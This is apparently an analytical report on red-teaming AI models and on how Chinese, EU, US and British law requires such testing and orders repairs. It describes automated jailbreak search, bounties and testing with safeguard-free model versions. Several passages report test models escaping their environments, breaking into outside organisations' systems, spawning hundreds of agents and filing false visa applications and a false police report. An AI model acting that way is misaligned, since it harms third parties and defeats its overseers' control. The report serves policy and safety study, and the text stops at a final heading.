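Automated search replaces the human attacker with a program, often another language model, that tries an approach, checks the result and tries something else. Anthropic does this with a model that has no safeguards and acts as a human red teamer. It can call the target up to 400 times per attempt, is told when a request has been blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. The tasks run on isolated computers, and a program checks whether each attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 in this test.

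Checking the outcome is much better than asking another model whether an answer looks harmful. This works for software but not for explosives, because the test would have to build a bomb. For explosives, experts have to read the text instead, which is slow and removes much of the advantage of automation.

Machines also make attempts easy to repeat, which changes what a success rate means. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 chances per harmful request and its rival had one final answer. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% are therefore very weak evidence of which method was better. Testers should always report the number of tries with the rate.

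A successful attack found by automated search counts as much as one found by a human, provided that somebody verifies it. OpenAI says it used universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red teaming to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. A failed search is evidence only about the attacker and budget used, and a better attacking model might soon succeed.

### Open bounties

In a bounty program, the developer invites outsiders to attack a system and pays for valid findings. The outsiders normally use the public product or a special test version. They work on their own time, so the time they spend is unknown and could range from ten minutes to several months. The developer's staff grade the submissions against published rules, which gives the company some power to decide what counts as a failure. An outside referee would help, particularly if a regulator will rely on the results.

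Bounty programmes give a developer access to a wider variety of ideas, because it can pay people whose ideas work without hiring everyone who might have an unusual one. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions bounty platforms as one way for third parties to gather evidence. Anthropic includes a bounty programme among its protections against chemical and biological misuse.

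A paid finding proves that a weakness existed. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many skilled people tried, or whether someone found a jailbreak and kept it secret. A higher reward makes an unclaimed bounty more reassuring, though probably no one can calculate how much more. If the bounty covers explosives, the organiser also has to handle submissions securely, since a winning entry may contain the instructions that the safeguard was meant to withhold.

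### Why adaptive testers learn more

A developer who knows the questions in a test bank can train a model to refuse exactly those questions. The model's score improves, but its answers to similar questions may be as dangerous as before. This can also happen unintentionally if the questions or close copies of them end up in the training data.

Secret questions help with that. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme that withholds test data from models before the test, starting with models that handle images as well as text. But testers still write secret questions before seeing how the defence responds, whereas an adaptive tester uses each response to choose the next attempt.

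An idealised case shows how much adapting to responses can matter. Suppose a safeguard has one weak spot among a million possible requests. A bank of 1,000 random requests has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. If an adaptive tester could learn from each response which half of the remaining requests held the weak spot, 20 attempts would be enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real refusals reveal far less, but testers and attackers can usually learn something from them.

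Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe a system that generated its tests automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did. They also warn that a success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible, which is a drawback if a developer wants to challenge the result. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats adaptive testing as a complement to fixed benchmarks, which seems right. A fixed set is better for tracking a product over time, but a clean score on one is weak evidence that the product would withstand a determined attacker.

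### Why testers ask for versions without safeguards

Testers need to know what would happen if a model's safeguards failed, and they can't learn this from a product that refuses. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its models' scores in several biological and chemical tests, so it used scores from an earlier version without the usual training to refuse. That version was an imperfect substitute because it still sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspects it made some errors more often than the finished model, such as overstating what a plan could achieve.

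Reporting capability and safeguard strength separately distinguishes models that have the same attack success rate but different risks. Let c be the chance that the unguarded model completes a dangerous task, and b the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If getting past them doesn't make the model less capable, the attacker succeeds with probability b × c. A 1% success rate could come from a very capable model behind strong safeguards (c = 1, b = 0.01) or from an incapable model with none (c = 0.01, b = 1). In the first case, one new jailbreak or a stolen copy of the weights could make success a hundred times more likely. In the second, adding safeguards would prevent little, because the model rarely completes the task even without them.

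Fable 5.1 is close to the first case. Its classifiers consistently detect the tasks in Anthropic's cyber capability tests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its scores are nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. A regulator who saw only those scores would not know that the underlying model can produce working browser attacks in 98% of trials.

A tester also has an easier job than most criminals if the developer can't ban their account and they know why each request was blocked. A successful attack under these conditions may exaggerate the danger from ordinary users, but a failed one is stronger evidence that the safeguard works. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers they have in mind. Without this information, nobody can tell whether the tester had too much help or too little.

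### The model and the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues also object that AI red teams neglect the wider system in which people use a model. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from the first proposal to retirement, and want red teams at every stage. For a chatbot that might help with explosives, such a team would ask questions that testers can't answer just by sending prompts and grading the responses, such as whether anyone reads the classifier's warnings, whether a banned user can open another account, and how the company decides who gets looser safeguards.

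Attackers use the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI, so Sinha and colleagues reject some specialists' view that red teams should concentrate on problems specific to AI. They add that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that good controls can make a system secure even when its parts are not. Anthropic's results give some support to the second point, since the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

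A more convincing reply is that thousands of products may use the same model, so finding a flaw in it once is efficient. A regulator can also specify a model test more precisely than an examination of a whole organisation. Majumdar and colleagues consider model tests complementary to system tests, so the disagreement is mostly about where to spend a limited budget.

What to test should depend on the harm. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous as soon as a user can read them, so most of the effort should go into testing the model and its filters. The damage the quarry's ordering agent can do depends on the company's choices, such as whether the agent can change a delivery address without a person's approval. Testing the model alone won't show the effect of those choices.

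## Where the law requires such testing

Few laws require anyone to test an AI model by attacking it. American states mostly require developers to publish their own testing policies, and Britain's testers examine models only when invited. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to run such tests, but leaves most of the details to a voluntary code. Chinese officials test chatbots themselves before the public can use them, though they seem to ask mainly about politics. None of these governments clearly requires testing whether a model will give bomb-making instructions.

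### From voluntary tests to state tests

These regimes differ most in how much choice they leave the developer, which shrinks from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Obligation | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer accepts outside testers and can stop at any time | Britain's AI Security Institute; US agreements with CAISI |
| Duty to publish a policy | The developer must publish how it tests and then keep to it | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 |
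| Duty to test oneself | The developer must run tests and keep the evidence | EU AI Act, Article 55; China's registration rules |
| Outside audit | Someone independent must examine the developer or its model | Illinois's SB 315 from 2028; usually also the EU's Code of Practice |
| Testing by the state | Officials or their contractors test the model, and the developer can't refuse | China, before launch; EU AI Act, Article 92, if the Commission chooses |

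A stronger legal requirement does not necessarily produce a better test. The British institute had no power over OpenAI, but its attacks still led the company to strengthen its safeguards. An official who tests a model with a list of political questions has far more power, but may learn nothing about whether the model gives dangerous answers about chemistry.

### China's question banks

Since 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation.

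The "T" in the standard's number marks it as a recommendation. But developers submit their question banks and other documents when they register, and *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an analysis of the 2024 draft by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, suggested that the standard might become binding in practice. NetEase, which sells compliance help, has said that provincial officials often demand higher scores than the draft did. NetEase has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also deals with these officials regularly.

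Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and Appendix B gives a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism or promoting terrorism | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
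| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must hold at least 2,000, so the developer can choose which of the risks the other 870 cover.

Appendix A doesn't mention explosives. A request for bomb-making instructions might fall under promoting terrorism or violence, although instructions need not promote anything. The request could also count as content that other laws prohibit, or as a danger to somebody's health. A developer could therefore meet the minimum with 50 questions about terrorist propaganda, without asking the model how to build a bomb.

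In the main test, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. Software using keywords or classifiers judges the answers to another draw of at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers in each set must be free of all 31 risks. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model could fail every question about terrorism and still pass.

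The standard also has a rule about refusals, which is better designed than a simple demand for caution because a model that refused everything would fail. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer everything else. The developer writes one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor samples at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, which allows up to 15 mistakes in each sample of 300.

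This protects some users better than others. The questions a model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health, but not chemistry or mining. A chatbot could therefore refuse every quarry engineer's question about a failed blast without lowering its score.

The standard suggests, as one way to make a model safer during training, building a bank of questions known to produce risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then retesting the model. This is a reasonable way to fix known failures if the retest uses different questions. Developers must update the banks for the formal assessment at least once a month, which helps, but the standard includes no instruction to keep training questions out of those banks.

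The standard also requires developers to regularly inspect their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and to monitor what users type for injection and other adversarial attacks. But the assessor checks both duties mainly by reading the developer's technical plans, logs and records. As Bit Wise pointed out about the draft, the question-and-answer tests don't require anyone to try a jailbreak.

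Some adversarial testing in China is voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invites companies to submit their models for safety evaluations. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's first tests in 2024 included prompt injection. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and found two high-risk and nine medium-risk. It anonymises most of its results, so customers can't use them to avoid dangerous models. ChinAI also summarises an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said the country's rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red teaming.

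### What Chinese officials do before a launch

After the company has tested its own model, officials test it too. The best description of this is in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The company gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, which officials use to question the model. Some of the lawyers had heard that the CAC gives this work to outside agencies. If the officials don't like the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again. One lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can keep adjusting and resubmitting the model, though some may have to do this for a long time.

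Nobody outside the process knows exactly what the officials ask. The lawyers agreed that politically sensitive content comes first. Davies's *Communist AI?* cites a Financial Times report that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the newspaper that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting". Keeping the questions and reasons secret makes it harder to train a model to pass the test, but also leaves developers with little idea of what to fix. When a model gives a dangerous chemistry answer, a regulator would do better to show the developer the failed conversation and keep other questions for the retest.

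Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang cited lawyers who thought companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's view fits the interviews better, since a company that can't launch without the regulator's approval effectively needs a licence. A later report, *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025), also supports his view. It says that Beijing formalised its rules in November 2025 and that chatbots must pass an ideological test before going public.

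The CAC had registered 190 models by August 2024, and ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) reports a total of 988 services by July 2026. Of these, 120 completed registration in May and June, or about two a day. Provincial offices may share the work, but each service seems very unlikely to get anything close to the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Fable 5.1.

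The public also learns very little from the tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and that only nine had results by launch. The companies may well have tested many more in private, but outsiders can't check how good those tests were or use them to compare models.

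That could change if the government builds better tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun work on a safety benchmark because of problems such as data leaks and false answers. A benchmark for those problems might not include attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model.

### Europe's duty to attack your own model

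The clearest requirement for such testing is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

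The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 55 is short and doesn't fix a number of attacks, a budget or a pass mark. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. A company can follow the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises what those who sign it promise:

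- They test whether safeguards work, whether attackers can get round them by jailbreaking or other means, and whether they weaken over time.
- Their testers have relevant expertise, enough computing power and, for most tasks, at least 20 business days.
- Testers get versions of the model without safeguards where appropriate.
- The report to the Commission's AI Office includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

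The random samples let a regulator tell harmless answers from dangerous ones, which a success rate alone doesn't allow. Because the samples are random, the developer can't show only its best examples.

Companies that sign the Code also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks are already acceptable under the Code, or if they search in good faith, for example through a 20-day public call, and find nobody suitable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the rule more strictly in November 2026. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the AI Act obliges the developer of a very capable model to use external experts. Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it, so her reading depends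 heavily on the Code.

Under the Code, the developer also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It sends its report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market and doesn't have to wait for approval. A Chinese developer needs the regulator's acceptance before release. The European approach avoids a queue and gives officials much more technical evidence, but they may find a serious weakness only after the public has the model.

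The duty has a large gap for explosives. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Conventional bombs aren't among them. A developer must also look for other dangers to public safety, but these count as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect across the EU market. Help with a car bomb would rarely meet that definition. Tests of chemical-weapons safeguards may incidentally expose jailbreaks that also work for explosives.

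Article 15 covers a different set of systems, those the Act calls "high-risk". It requires them to withstand attempts to change their behaviour, and specifically mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, such as choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it can explain how explosives work. Article 15 requires a result rather than a particular test, but a developer could hardly show that its system resists attacks without attacking it.

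That article doesn't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a process that would normally begin with the AI Office asking for information. If the reply is inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation and then require changes. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a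 fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq dates them to August 29. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, which is probably right because his firm represents developers before the AI Office. He adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluation.

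On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

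In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

The Commission may not be ready to do much testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the Code's chairs called for a safety unit of 100 people and far more competitive hiring. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, although they had written the rules with only five to 15 companies in mind.

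An open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to move beyond requests and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the EU must be able to check what companies declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations. They are right that this reliance is a weakness, because a developer that tests its own model with weak attacks can still produce a tidy report. The surest way to expose weak testing is for someone else to attack the same model harder.

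### American agreements and state laws

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test their models against attack. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's testing still depends on such agreements.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. The order binds federal agencies, but Congress can override it with a statute. It left the government other ways to intervene, such as the export controls the government put on two Anthropic models the same month. The White House Accord of September 2026 is an agreement, not a statute, so it doesn't bind developers that haven't joined it.

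The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, including adversarial tests by red teams. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part, and those that released a system without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Of the American proposals and laws discussed here, this one is closest to the testing that Chinese officials do, but it focuses on dangerous capabilities and loss of control instead of political speech.

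California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, explains that major developers must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk and how they respond to it. The law doesn't prescribe any method, but companies must follow the framework they publish. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

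SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. A company that promises 200 hours of red teaming breaks the law if it does only 100, even though it would have complied by promising a short question bank and running it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Publicity discourages this, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework and ask why it got weaker.

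Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law also requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys the model. Larger developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they can lawfully report that none did.

SB 53 is even less likely than the European rules to require a test for bomb-making instructions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or large financial losses. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight,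 but not a model helping with conventional explosives.

The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion follows the argument that a model does little harm by repeating published information, and it has the same weakness when a model works out why a particular device failed. A court would then have to decide whether scattered public facts were "substantially similar" to the model's advice.

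New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it leaves the choice of tests mostly to the company.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. Their effect on model safety depends on whether the auditors attack the model themselves or only read the company's records.

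### When testing is itself a crime

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers but almost no law to support them. The AI Security Institute can't make a company hand over a model or punish one that refuses, so a company that wants to keep a weakness quiet can choose not to have its model tested. The chairs of the European Code remarked that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", though they meant it as praise for its success in hiring experts.

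Britain has, however, changed the law to permit one kind of hostile test, which checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. Creating or possessing such images is a crime there, even if an AI made them, so before the change a tester who got a generator to produce one would have broken the law. Developers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as what was in the training data, or wait for offenders to show that a released model could produce the images.

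In November 2025 the UK government proposed a testing scheme through the Crime and Policing Bill. It lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It allows testing but doesn't require it, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory.

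Testers face a milder version of this problem with explosives. A tester who gets a chatbot to write correct bomb-making instructions and saves them as evidence needs a reasonable excuse under section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act. The Act recognises journalism and academic research as excuses. Safety testing for a company probably qualifies too, but a tester might have to argue this in court. The American statute poses less risk to honest testers because they have no violent purpose.

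Testers may also need permission from the owners of the computers they use in a test. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in both Britain and the United States, so someone who plants hidden instructions on another company's server to test whether an AI agent follows them could face prosecution, even if the agent's developer approved the test. A tester who sends forbidden requests without the developer's approval usually breaks the terms of service and can lose their account.

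Companies that sign the European Code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against good-faith testers. In return, testers must not disrupt the service, mishandle sensitive data or endanger the public, and must follow the rules for disclosing what they find. They can normally publish within 30 business days. This is useful protection against a developer, but a company cannot guarantee that testers won't be prosecuted.

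In summer 2026, AI models being tested broke into the systems of organisations that hadn't agreed to take part, which showed that consent between a developer and its testers isn't always enough. ECO reports that during one test, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 autonomous agents, which together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations because a testing partner's supposedly closed environment had internet access.

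Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the European market. The companies may challenge this reading. If it holds, Article 55 will require developers to attack their own models, and they could be investigated under the same Act if a model escapes during a test.

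## What a regulator can order a developer to change

When a test shows that a chatbot gives working bomb-making instructions, a regulator with the power to act can issue a corrective order, which is a binding demand that the developer change, restrict or withdraw the model.

| Order | What the developer must do in the explosives case | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an output | Make sure users no longer get working instructions, by whatever means | The model, probably with the knowledge still in it |
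| Use a named method | Retrain the model to refuse, for example, even if a filter would be quicker | A changed model that may still answer |
| Restrict access | Offer the model only to some users, such as verified quarry companies | Whatever those users can get out of it |
| Withdraw the model | Take the service offline | The weights, which the developer can put back into service |
| Delete the model | Destroy the weights | The training data and the staff who know how to build another model |

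Withdrawing a model is the easiest change for a regulator to check, because anyone can see whether a service is running. Retraining is much harder to confirm from outside, because a new filter can produce the same refusals.

### A result or a method

A regulator that orders a developer to stop an output sets the result and lets the developer choose the method. This makes sense because the developer knows its system better than any official, and because methods change quickly. It also allows the developer to use a quick fix, such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5.

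An order that requires a result is hard to define, because no developer can guarantee that a forbidden answer will never appear. The order can set a maximum failure rate instead, but somebody then has to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader, and each choice changes the rate. A developer can also reach a low rate by blocking too much, for example every message that mentions explosives, so the order also needs to limit how often harmless messages are blocked, as China's standard does.

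A regulator that prescribes a method avoids most of the argument over measurement. An official can check the training records, and the company knows when it has done enough. The method can also change the model itself, which a filter does not, and this matters if the developer plans to publish the weights. But a company can comply with the order faithfully and still have a model that explains how to build a bomb.

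For most failures, a regulator would do better to prescribe a result and a test for it than to prescribe a method. Prescribing a method makes more sense where a filter can't work, or where the company did something wrong in building the model, such as training it on data it had no right to use.

### China's "model optimization training"

China's rules combine both approaches by requiring a result and naming a method. Article 14 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies as soon as a company discovers illegal content, without an order from a regulator. The company must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content and remove it. It must also make corrections using measures "such as model optimization training" and report to the authorities. Because of the words "such as", a company could argue that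 a better filter is also a correction.

Under Article 21, regulators first punish companies that break the rules with the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, circulate a criticism of the company or order corrections within a set period. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. For services based abroad, Article 20 lets the internet regulator arrange "technical measures", which in practice could mean blocking the services.

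The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI measures gave companies three months to stop their models from generating illegal content again, through model optimization training (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023, *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*). The final version, issued that July, has no such deadline.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* cites an official reason for dropping the three-month rule. China Briefing places the change in a wider shift towards helping the industry grow, which is probably most of the explanation. The same revision removed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a requirement to verify users' real names, and it added a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation. A technical problem may also have contributed. Further training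 makes an answer less likely but can't guarantee that it never returns, so a company could have trained its model diligently for three months and still broken the rule with one bad answer.

Article 21 still lets regulators set a deadline in each case. This seems better than a fixed three-month deadline, which is far too long to leave a filter that lets bomb-making instructions through and may be too short for a company that has to repeat pre-training.

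### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

In Europe the main power to demand changes to a general-purpose model is Article 93 of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* lists as applying from August 2, 2026. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lets the European Commission "request" that a developer:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
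- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer can't safely ignore such a request, because Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for doing so as for obstructing an evaluation.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which requires developers to run adversarial tests. The Commission can fine a developer for testing its model badly, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request a specific repair. Withdrawal only has to meet the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A literal reading would therefore let the Commission take a model off the market with less evidence than it needs to have one repaired. A court would probably not accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

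Because Article 93 requires a systemic risk, it is also a weak tool against a model that helps with ordinary bombs, unless the same jailbreak gets the model to help with chemical weapons too.

Before requesting anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This could be quick, and people who understand the model would design the fix. But a developer has an interest in offering whatever costs it least, so the Commission would need enough expertise to recognize and refuse a poor offer. The Commission has not yet used any of these powers.

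### Orders to delete a model

American consumer protection law has produced the most drastic orders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and since 2019 it has required several companies to destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data. The first was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

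The FTC reached similar settlements with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in 2022, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to deletion and to a five-year ban on using such systems for security.

Deletion makes sense in these cases because a company that could pay a fine and keep the model would still profit from the data. It is a poor remedy for a model that can produce instructions for making explosives. Everalbum could in principle have built a new model without the disputed photos, but a developer that deleted a language model and trained another on the same ordinary chemistry texts would soon have the same problem. Deletion would also cost the developer far more, because leading models are expensive to develop. Most of the FTC's cases ended in settlements, so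 courts have rarely had to decide how far the power to order deletion extends.

A regulator can also ask a company to stop using certain data. *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X in November 2026 to stop training AI models on information that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and that X suspended the practice. The pause keeps the data out of later training but does not change models that X had already trained on it.

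### A recall by software update

The closest American precedent for ordering a repair and then checking it is car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make a manufacturer fix a safety defect. In 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to pay attention, and it concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023. The recall was formally voluntary, but NHTSA could have tried to compel one.

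Tesla sent out the fix as a software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and the car could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention from using the steering feature. NHTSA let Tesla choose this remedy, then opened a review of the recall in April 2024 to see whether it had worked, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of them. The agency also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

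American vehicle recalls are a good pattern for regulating AI models. The regulator names the defect, the company picks the fix, and the regulator tests the fix and reopens the matter if it looks weak. This process relies on a law that defines a vehicle defect and requires the manufacturer to fix it, and on the wreckage and police reports that crashes leave. AI regulators mostly lack such laws and evidence. Someone who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot, for example, has no reason to report it.

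### The White House's demand in October 2026

The US government has since asked AI companies for something that sounds similar. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a choice. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes one in which a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department web form. The Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* describes another, which involved a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police.

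The statement warned that the government would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but it did not specify any penalties, how compliance would be checked, or what counts as a repair. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes the task force's head, Jay Clayton, as saying officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and "prevent this from happening again". Patching another organisation's website is a definite task, but nobody can fully guarantee that a model will not misbehave again.

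Clayton also said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, which weakens the claim that reporting was already compulsory. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. A month before the October statement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models caused before release. The statement is therefore best understood as political pressure rather than a corrective order, though it may be enough to persuade a company that depends on the government's goodwill to act.

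### The Grok images

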